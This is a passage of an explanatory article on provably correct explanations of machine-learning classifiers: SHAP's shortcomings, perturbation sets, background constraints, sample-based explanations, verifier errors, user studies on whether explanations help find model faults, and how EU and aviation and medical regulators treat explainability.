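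An earlier experiment by Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's scores with the exact Shapley values they are meant to match, so its results don't depend on the relevance test. They used decision trees trained on six datasets with yes-or-no features. SHAP ranked all the features in the correct order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. For about 30% of the inputs, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order, out of at most 45. Some of these errors may be between features with almost equal scores, where the order hardly matters. A developer who relies on the ranking should still use SHAP's exact mode when there are few enough features to allow it.

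### Does SHAP answer a different question?

The main defense of SHAP is that it measures each feature's average contribution to the output, and was never meant to find features that guarantee a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a similar objection to earlier criticism, that some tools aim to rank features by importance, not to select a sufficient set. On this view, the score of 1 for the man's job is correct, because having a job raises the average limit across all applicants.

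The defense is mathematically sound, and for some purposes SHAP's scores are clearly better. Suppose a model estimates a flat's monthly rent as 500 dollars, plus 400 if the flat is central and 5 if there is a bike rack. If each feature is present in half of all flats, SHAP gives a central flat with a bike rack a score of 200 for the location and 2.5 for the bike rack. Only the two features together guarantee the exact rent, so the corrected scores are 1/2 each, as if the features mattered equally. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow the user to treat similar outputs as the same. With a tolerance of 10 dollars, the location gets 1 and the bike rack 0. These scores are more sensible, but they depend on a tolerance that someone has to choose.

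A SHAP score that the relevance test counts as an error can still reveal bias. The earlier lender decides only by postcode and approves 80% of one racial group but 20% of another. Assume the groups are equally large. For an approved applicant from the first group, the postcode alone guarantees approval, so race is irrelevant. One version of SHAP averages over people who share the fixed features. Knowing the applicant's race raises the average approval rate from 50% to 80%, and race gets a score of 0.15. This score fails the relevance test, but it points to the discrimination by proxy that the formal bias test misses. Another common version fills in the other features without regard to how they are related, and gives race a score of zero.

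The critics' calculations assume that all combinations of features are equally likely, which affects the scores in their examples. If three quarters of the applicants for a credit limit had jobs, the man's sex would get a score of −0.5 instead of 0, so the protected feature would no longer be hidden. But his job would still get a non-zero score, 0.5, although having a job makes no difference to any man's limit.

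The defense is much weaker when people use the scores to explain a single decision. The man wants to know why his limit is 10,000 dollars, and an auditor wants to know whether his sex could have changed it. The relevance test fits both questions, while SHAP's scores give the wrong impression. A developer can still use SHAP to see how a model treats its inputs on average. But ruling out a protected feature because its score is low, or blaming a feature for a particular mistake because its score is high, requires a separate check with a verifier or at least with direct changes to the input.

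In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) criticize SHAP without using the relevance test. They ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. Before seeing the explanation, the person knows the type of model, such as a decision tree, and its prediction for one input. The explanation then rules out some of the models that fit this knowledge. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group, measured by how well they could fit random data.

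By this standard, SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees in general. If a tree can be arbitrarily deep, the trees that share a prediction and its SHAP scores can still vary as much as before. The scores become informative if the tree is known to be shallow. For models that just add up the effects of their features, like the one for rents, SHAP recovers those effects. But the scores are least informative for complicated models, which are the ones people most need explained.

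The same results hold for anchors, so replacing scores with short rules isn't enough. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. An abductive explanation does something similar, because it guarantees the same prediction for every input that matches it. How much this tells the user depends on how many inputs match. "He is a man" determines the credit limit for half of all applicants, while an explanation that fixes most of an image's pixels at their exact values may cover almost no other image the model will receive.

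## What does the guarantee leave out?

A proof of robustness covers only the inputs in the perturbation set, so it misses inputs that matter if the set is too narrow. If the set is too wide, inputs that could never occur can determine the result. The proof is also about a mathematical description of the model, which may differ slightly from the program that makes the decisions.

### Points that are not words

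La Malfa and colleagues let a word's embedding move either up to a distance ε (the ε-ball) or within the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its k nearest words.

The sides of the box are parallel to the axes, so each number in the embedding can vary separately between its lowest and highest value among those k words.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the three closest words were at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The box would contain every point with a first number from 0 to 2 and a second from 0 to 3, including the corner (2, 3), which is not one of the three words. Almost all the points in a box or a ball don't correspond to any word, because a vocabulary is finite.

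The researchers use a box because verifiers can handle it faster than a shape that fits the words more tightly. A prediction that holds throughout the box holds for every real word inside. Because the box fits more loosely, though, a prediction that fails somewhere in it may still hold for all the real words.

The size of the set also matters. At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the "lord of the rings" review was already the full text, and in another test the program timed out at some values of ε without returning an explanation. An ε of 0.1 is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the embeddings are. La Malfa and colleagues found k easier to interpret and adjust, and a developer can at least print and read the k words.

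A verdict of bias therefore depends on the perturbation set, so the verdicts on the *Austin Powers* review (k = 27) and the *Frida* review (k = 375) are not equally strong. A verdict of no bias can also mislead. At k = 5, the box around "Taymor" might contain no other director's name, and the proof would then show nothing about how the network treats directors.

Increasing k can add counterexamples but never removes any, so the verdict can change only once, from unbiased to biased. A developer can find the value of k at which it changes by binary search, which takes about ten verifier calls for values up to 1,000. Reporting that value and the words in the box would be more informative than reporting the verdict alone.

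### Animals that could not exist

The proof about the pit viper covers every combination of its features, even legless animals with feathers. An explanation may need extra conditions to account for such combinations.

The original explanation had six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, zero legs and a tail. If we tell the solver that animals with feathers have two legs and that animals with six legs have no backbone, five conditions are enough. The program can drop "no feathers", because an animal with zero legs can't have feathers. Alternatively, it can keep "no feathers" and drop the condition on legs, because an animal with a backbone can't have six legs.

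The contrastive explanations get longer. Changing only the feathers used to be enough, but a legless animal can't have feathers, so the number of legs now has to change too. This makes the alternative more realistic.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract such facts from data in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their program looks for short if-then rules that predict each feature in turn and hold in every training row, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". It then adds these rules to the solver's conditions, so that no counterexample can break them.

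The researchers tested this on 24 public datasets, some in several versions. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees with 25 trees per class.

| Dataset | Abductive, no rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
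| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Binarized neural networks benefited even more on the Adult data, where the average abductive explanation shrank from 7.51 features to 3.00.

The rules also change how often heuristic explanations fail. The next table shows the average percentage of explanations that passed the solver's check.

| Tool | Boosted trees, no rules | Boosted trees, with rules | Binarized networks, no rules | Binarized networks, with rules |
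|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.3 | 60.6 | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| SHAP | 72.9 | 93.8 | 58.9 | 95.0 |
| Anchors | 13.9 | 73.0 | 6.6 | 70.1 |

For boosted trees, the failure rate of Anchors drops from 86% to 27%, so the 2019 audit, which allowed every combination of values, was probably much too strict. SHAP's high scores are less impressive than they look, because Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose score supports the prediction as part of the explanation, and most of the explanations that passed contained unnecessary features.

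The lower failure rates depend on the rules being true, and a rule that holds in every training row can still be a coincidence. On data the program had not used, the average rule was just over 99% accurate. But the program found almost 2,000 rules per dataset, so if each fails for 1% of new rows, the average new row breaks about 20 of them. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but the proof doesn't cover a row that breaks even one rule, and those rows could describe the people an auditor is worried about. The true failure rate of Anchors in these tests is therefore probably between 27% and 86%.

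To address this, Yu and colleagues show which rules an explanation depends on. Their program first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If not, it removes the rules one at a time and restores each one that the proof needs. Most of these rules are short enough to read. On the Compas data, over 98% had at most four parts. A loan officer can accept a rule such as "husbands are married" and question one that seems accidental.

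Constraints can also create redundant explanations. With the two facts about legs as constraints, the pit viper has four abductive explanations instead of two. Each combines no milk, a backbone and no fins with either no feathers or zero legs, and either a tail or venom.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that the number of abductive explanations can grow exponentially. In an example adapted from theirs, a model admits every student with an overall pass, and the school gives an overall pass to exactly those students who passed at least 10 of 20 tests. If a student passed all 20, any ten of those results guarantee admission, which gives 184,756 abductive explanations. "Overall pass", the only feature the model uses, is one more.

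Their remedy is the coverage rule that Cooper and Bousdira later applied to fairness. It discards an explanation if another covers all the same possible inputs and more. For the student, the rule leaves only "overall pass". For the pit viper, it discards the two explanations with "zero legs", because "no feathers" covers all legless animals and others too.

Checking that no other explanation has wider coverage is harder than checking for a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also study a version that needs less computation and uses only a sample of inputs.

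### When the proof covers only a sample

For a sample-based explanation, the program compares the instance with the other rows in a table. Marques-Silva's slides, which draw on a 2025 paper by him and his colleagues, give an example with seven rows, where the last row is the instance.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
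| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four rows have the prediction 0. The third row differs from the instance only in x₁ and x₂, and the fourth only in x₁ and x₄. The first two rows differ in all of x₁, x₂ and x₄, so they give no new minimal set. The contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₄}. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from each of these, namely {x₁} and {x₂, x₄}.

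This works for any model a developer can query, and it is fast. With m rows and n features, finding an abductive explanation takes on the order of m × n² steps. For 30,000 rows and 14 features, that is about six million steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. There are never more contrastive explanations than rows.

But almost no evidence supports the explanation {x₂, x₄}. The instance is the only row in which both features are 1, so no other row tests the explanation. The explanation {x₁} has only slightly more support, since the sample contains three of the eight possible inputs with x₁ = 1.

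Cooper and Amgoud give an example in which a sample-based explanation is wrong. Their model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ and x₄ are both 1. Every sampled row with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1, so x₁ = 1 counts as an explanation for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). But the model outputs 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0).

Sample-based explanations can contradict each other. When proofs cover every possible input, explanations of different predictions can never apply to the same input, because the model would have to give that input two different predictions. Cooper and Amgoud call this property coherence and prove that sample-based explanations lack it. They imagine a program that classifies a mouse as a mammal, with the explanation that it gives milk, and an eagle as not a mammal, with the explanation that it lays eggs. Both explanations apply to a platypus, which gives milk and lays eggs.

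The seven rows have the same problem. For the fourth row, x₁ = 0 is enough to explain the prediction 0. For the last row, x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1 explain the prediction 1. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) matches both explanations, so one of them must be wrong.

A gap in the sample can also hide bias. The small lender from the bias test approves all applicants with a good credit record, and also men with a steady job. For a man with a job but no good credit record, the only abductive explanation is "job and male". The lender rejects women with the same record and a job, and they are the only applicants it treats unfairly. If the sample contains none of these women, "job" becomes an explanation by itself, and the decision seems unbiased.

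Developers can reduce these risks by querying the model on a larger sample of inputs. They should then test the explanation on inputs outside that sample, because the program chose it for having no counterexamples within the sample. Passing this test is useful evidence but gives only a statistical guarantee, like that of Anchors.

### Which explanation to show

Even when a proof covers the right inputs, a single abductive explanation may mislead. In Marques-Silva's slides, a small decision tree's prediction has two abductive explanations, {x₁, x₄} and {x₃, x₄}. Suppose the tree rejects loan applicants, and x₁ means low income. An applicant who sees only {x₁, x₄} may raise her income and be rejected again, because x₃ and x₄ still guarantee the rejection. A lender could also choose to show only the explanation that embarrasses it least.

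A program can use hitting sets to find all the explanations:

1. It proposes a smallest set of features that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and doesn't contain any abductive explanation found so far.
2. If the verifier proves that this set is robust, the program records it as an abductive explanation. Otherwise, it reduces the features changed in the counterexample to a contrastive explanation and records that.
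3. It repeats these steps until no such set is left.

For the tree, the program starts with the empty set, which fails and might yield the contrastive explanation {x₄}. The next proposal, {x₄}, also fails and yields {x₁, x₃}. The proposals {x₁, x₄} and {x₃, x₄} both succeed, and nothing else is left to try.

The complete list shows that x₂ is irrelevant and that x₄, which is in both abductive explanations, is indispensable. Marques-Silva points out in his slides that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. A developer can therefore find the relevant features from whichever list is easier to compute.

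For larger models, the full list of explanations may be too long to compute or read. Yu and colleagues stopped after the 20 smallest explanations for each input. Asking a specific question often makes more sense. One verifier call is enough to find out whether any explanation avoids a protected feature, and an applicant who wants a different decision needs a contrastive explanation, preferably one she can act on.

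### Ranges and regions

An abductive explanation holds features at exact values. If the features are continuous measurements, hardly any other input will match them. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, compare this with more general explanations, using a network with three inputs between 0 and 4. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

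and predicts class c₁ if h₁ ≥ 4h₂, and class c₂ otherwise. For the instance (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so the prediction is c₁. The last column in the table is a simple volume calculation.

| Type | Explanation | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
| Ranges | x₁ from 1 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4 | 19% |
| Region | x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 | 50% |

The guarantee for this region is easy to prove. Since x₂ can't exceed 4, h₂ is zero whenever x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, and h₁ is never negative. The network predicts c₁ for about 91% of all inputs, so even this explanation leaves out many inputs with that prediction.

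Inflated explanations start from an abductive explanation and widen each value as far as the proof allows. This also works for features that aren't continuous. For the pit viper, "zero legs" becomes "any number of legs except six". Ranges would be particularly useful for the aircraft on the taxiway, because the original proof stops applying if any kept pixel gets slightly brighter.

The explanation depends on which feature the program widens first. If it starts with x₃ in the small network, it ends with x₃ from 2 to 4 and x₁ from 1 to 4, which covers 37.5% of the inputs. If it starts with x₁, it ends with x₁ from 1/6 to 4 and x₃ from 3 to 4, which covers 24%. Neither explanation can be widened further, so a prediction can still have several explanations.

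A space explanation can describe a region of any shape. Kolárik and colleagues compute space explanations with a program called SpEXplAIn, which uses Craig interpolation. One formula describes the instance, and another describes the network and requires it to predict a different class. From the solver's proof that these two formulas contradict each other, the program derives a third formula that follows from the first and contradicts the second. This third formula is the explanation, because no input that satisfies it can get a different prediction.

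These formulas are often sets of inequalities like x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. They are easy to understand with three features, but most doctors would get little from an inequality that combines 30 medical measurements. The user can limit the problem by generalizing only a few features and leaving the rest unchanged.

The guarantee also covers only inputs within a set range. The proof for x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, for example, assumes that no input exceeds 4. If a faulty sensor reports x₂ = 10 while x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 3, then h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 6, and the network predicts c₂. A system that relies on the proof therefore has to check that its inputs are in range.

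When a proof covers only small changes, Kolárik and colleagues include the distance limit, ε, in the explanation itself. A reader would see "these words, and every other word within ε of the original", which makes it harder to overlook which changes the proof covers.

### Errors in the software

The guarantee is only as reliable as the software that produces it. A developer can detect a false counterexample by running the model on it, but there is no such simple test when the verifier wrongly reports that there are no counterexamples.

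Rounding is one possible cause. The widest ranges for the small network include the input (1, 4, 2), where h₁ and 4h₂ are both exactly 4. In exact arithmetic, the tie goes to c₁. But computers round most fractions, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differs slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In a network whose weights require rounding, such an error could change the predicted class when two classes are nearly tied.

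A verifier that uses exact arithmetic might prove something that isn't true of the deployed model, because the model rounds its calculations. A verifier that rounds might miss a counterexample. To guard against both problems, the verifier can require the predicted class to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error.

If the solver can output a proof, a separate check catches errors in the solver's proof, but not in the translation of the model into formulas or in the code that decides which features to keep. Proving that the explanation program itself is correct is more thorough. Marques-Silva's slides list certification among the field's newer topics.

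Developers can also run less demanding tests. They can give the deployed model many random inputs that match the explanation and lie within the perturbation set. If any prediction differs, there is an error somewhere. They can also compare the list of abductive explanations with the list of contrastive ones, since the same features must appear in both.

An example in Yu and colleagues' paper fails this comparison. Their model predicts a high income for married people, a low income for unmarried men whose relationship is not "husband", and a high income for everyone else. The instance is a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", so the model predicts a low income. The only background rule is that men who are not in a family are separated.

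The paper correctly gives "relationship and sex" as the abductive explanation, and there are no others. But it gives "status and relationship" as a contrastive explanation, although status isn't in the abductive one. The contrastive explanation shouldn't include status, because changing the relationship to "husband" is enough to change the prediction, and the background rule allows that change. This is a mistake in an illustration, not evidence of a bug in the paper's program, but developers can look for bugs by comparing the two kinds of explanation in the same way.

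## Do these explanations help the people who build and certify models?

A proof can show that an explanation is correct about a model, but not that reading it helps people find more of the model's faults. To test that, researchers have to give explanations to only some participants and compare how well each group finds faults. There seems to be no published experiment that does this with abductive explanations of a trained model, or with any other proved explanation.

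Most existing experiments tested heatmaps or feature weights, so their results don't apply directly to proved explanations. But they show how people can make bad decisions even when an explanation is correct.

### Looking for planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps of the most important pixels, and then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

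Across the study's three kinds of heatmap, testers gave median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 to a sound model, 2, 2 and 3 to a model that relied on the background of the picture, and 1, 2 and 1 to a model trained on wrong labels. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps for the background model marked an unexpected part of the picture, but they didn't reject that model as clearly as the other faulty ones. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because of its predictions.

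The heatmaps were probably not the problem. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. It learned to tell the two backgrounds apart even without animals, and the heatmaps correctly marked the background. A proof would have made such an explanation more certain, but the testers struggled to decide what to do about it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a comparison group without explanations. About half of their 200 participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants that the model might have learned misleading signals, such as a tag or stripes in the picture. The table shows the median ratings on the same scale.

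| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who weren't warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, a sign of doubt but not rejection. The training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Small differences deserve caution, because the warned group without explanations rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

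The only people who clearly rejected the faulty model were those who had a warning and saw the concept explanations. The concept tool measures how much a prediction depends on something the user names in advance, such as stripes, so someone has to suspect the stripes first. The formal bias test also requires an auditor to decide first which features to protect.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation tools may detect unknown misleading signals after all. But it proposes a way to score the tools, and users can overlook information that a tool provides.

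A robust explanation could in principle reveal a signal nobody suspected. Suppose a network detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and an engineer examines an X-ray without a tag. If drawing a tag in the empty corner would change the prediction, every robust explanation must include at least one pixel from that corner. This works only if the perturbation set allows changes large enough to draw a tag, and proofs for large image networks usually cover only small changes. The engineer would also have to notice the corner pixels among hundreds of others.

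Showing many explanations together may work better. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), crowd workers looked for a fault caused by missing values in the data. The researchers combined the explanations for 1,000 data points in scatter plots. Workers who saw SHAP scores, or the curves of a simple model that adds up one effect per feature, consistently did better than those who saw LIME explanations or only predictions.

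Developers could try something similar with abductive explanations, by charting how often each feature occurs in them. Repairs on the US census data took 0.41 seconds on average, and at that rate 1,000 explanations would take about seven minutes. Whether such a chart would help people find more faults is untested.

### Judging whether a model is fair

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations on loan decisions with 350 participants. Each participant saw ten applicants and the model's predictions, then judged who would repay on time. The model was deliberately biased and predicted timely repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women. One version used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, where attending a women's college counted against the applicant.

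Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed. The chart made people more likely to recognize that the model was unfair when the model used gender, but did not significantly change their view of its fairness when the model used the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women, so their decisions became less fair, although the researchers estimate that they also became more accurate.

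Inaccurate explanations can't account for this result. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up one contribution per feature, and the chart showed those contributions exactly. But the chart included only five of the 14 ordinary loan features, plus gender or university.

After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told everyone that the model favored men. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges mostly women attend. Without the chart, people who learned both facts rated the model as less fair, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer. Among people with the chart, the disclosures in the university version improved both their judgment of the model and their decisions. In the gender version, people with the chart accepted more women after the disclosure, but the gap between men and women didn't shrink significantly.

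Explanations may therefore be more useful if they include a plain statement of the bias. A verifier can produce such a statement for a protected feature (for example, "the model would reject this applicant if only the gender were different"), but a person still has to connect a proxy like the university with gender.

Even with such a statement, it seems unwise to leave a biased model in use and expect loan officers to correct it. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

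### What a correct explanation leaves to the reader

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the correctness of explanations directly. Its 200 participants tried to predict how a simulated classifier would label a wavy line. The label depended on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only part of it covered the stretch. Everyone practiced on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 labels without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

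| Correctness of the heatmap | Average correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. But even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule.

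People had to work out for themselves what to look for in the places the heatmap highlighted. An abductive explanation has a similar limitation. The one for the misclassified newt lists the tail as one of six conditions but doesn't show that a tail lowers the amphibian score. The comparison is only suggestive, because Baer and colleagues used artificial heatmaps and no trained model. They also had no group without explanations.

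Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing formal explanations, reported in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They asked 99 people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. The explanations followed exactly from logical rules, but the researchers wrote those rules themselves, so there was no trained model to explain.

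One rule was that a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. The researchers simplified the explanations in two ways:

- Removal left out details that made no difference among the cases in the study. If every flower had spiky leaves, the explanation didn't mention them.
- Clustering merged details that led to the same conclusion, such as "water or mud" for two habitats that both show a need for water.

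People who saw clustered explanations classified the new cases more accurately than those who saw the full ones. People who saw explanations with both simplifications were also faster. Removal alone didn't significantly improve accuracy, and neither method significantly changed people's confidence.

The evidence is weak, because the overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049) and three of the four groups had fewer than 20 people. Still, clustering resembles the inflated explanations that replace "zero legs" with "any number of legs except six", so inflated explanations might be easier to apply than ones with exact values. Removal resembles dropping irrelevant features, but only for a sample of cases, because an abductive explanation that covers every possible flower would have to keep the spiky leaves.

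In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) presents EVA, which he describes as the first heatmap method for image networks with formal guarantees. He also reports that heatmap methods were enough to identify biases in simpler cases but were of little use to real users in complex ones. This finding covers heatmap methods as a group, so it doesn't show whether formal guarantees make them more useful.

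### Length, pixels and the word "proved"

Proved explanations may be too long for people to use. In the audit of boosted trees, repairing the Anchors rules for German credit applicants raised their average length from 2.2 to 9.0 conditions. In early results for small neural networks, reported in slides from the French research institute ANITI (2023), explanations averaged 8.8 of 14 features for Australian credit data and 19.3 of 32 for back pain data, but only 4.6 of 16 for voting data. Yu and colleagues found that a verifier can also shorten many explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors.

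Some safety-critical models have so few inputs that the length of an explanation is not a problem. The same slides include networks from a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. These networks have five inputs, such as distance and speed, and none of the explanations shown uses more than four. An engineer can easily read an explanation that short, but the slowest one took almost four hours to compute, if the times are in seconds.

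An explanation made of several hundred pixels is hard to judge because the reader has to recognize a meaningful shape in it. In *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), participants compared image parts selected by people with parts selected by Anchors. They trusted the human selections more and expected explanations to match their intuition. A reviewer with the same expectation might approve a model because the highlighted pixels lie on a traffic sign, without checking what the network does with them. Explanations that use concepts instead of pixels would be easier to read but harder to prove.

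People can also find an explanation easy and still misunderstand it. In a small pilot study from *LIMEtree* (2020), every participant rated LIME explanations as easy or very easy to use, yet they answered 25% more questions correctly with an alternative that showed a small decision tree. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people who saw the least correct heatmaps agreed that they understood the AI, although their group did barely better than chance.

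The word "proved" could make this overconfidence worse, though no study seems to have tested this. A reader may take a guarantee about small changes to one input as a guarantee about the whole model. Even the researchers who tested the aircraft taxiing network claimed more about weather changes than their proof covered.

A direct test would be possible. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose between two models with similar accuracy, only one of which had a fault. Researchers could repeat it with four groups:

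- The first sees only predictions.
- The second also sees rules from Anchors.
- The third sees the repaired rules instead.
- The fourth sees the repaired rules with the label "proved".

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the repair helps people find the fault. If the fault lies outside the perturbation set, comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether the label creates false confidence.

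### What regulators ask for

The main European rules on high-risk AI, and current guidance for aviation and medical devices, don't appear to require proved explanations. They don't rule out such explanations either, so a developer could submit them as supporting evidence.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

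The Act doesn't prescribe a method for computing explanations. An abductive explanation could help a bank state the main elements of a loan decision correctly, but a list of nine conditions might not be clear to the applicant. The explanation also wouldn't describe the model's role in the bank's procedure.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86, originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, is in a different chapter, so the postponement may not cover it.

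Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to aviation, for which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) develops separate rules. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for people who use the system in operation, such as pilots. A list of pixels might help an investigator but would be useless to a pilot while taxiing.

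The concept paper is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, a step toward binding rules. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, which is mainly about proving properties such as stability under small input changes. This is close to what a robust explanation guarantees. For the taxiing network, a developer could therefore present the proof behind an explanation as evidence of robustness, even if nobody finds the highlighted pixels helpful.

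In 2024, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which recommends telling users how a device reaches its results, when that information is available, in a form that suits them. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices discusses how to test whether users can understand and apply the information they receive. Provably robust explanations still need such tests, because a proof of robustness doesn't show that users can understand or apply an explanation.

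A developer who submits proved explanations should include enough detail for a reviewer to check what they cover:

- the exact version of the model, including any processing of the input before the model receives it
- the perturbation set in terms the reviewer can understand, with any constraints the proof assumes
- the verifier and its settings, and the result of any independent check of the proof
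- how the developer chose the inputs, and how many of them led to a counterexample or a timeout
- the results of a user study, if the developer claims that the explanations help people find faults
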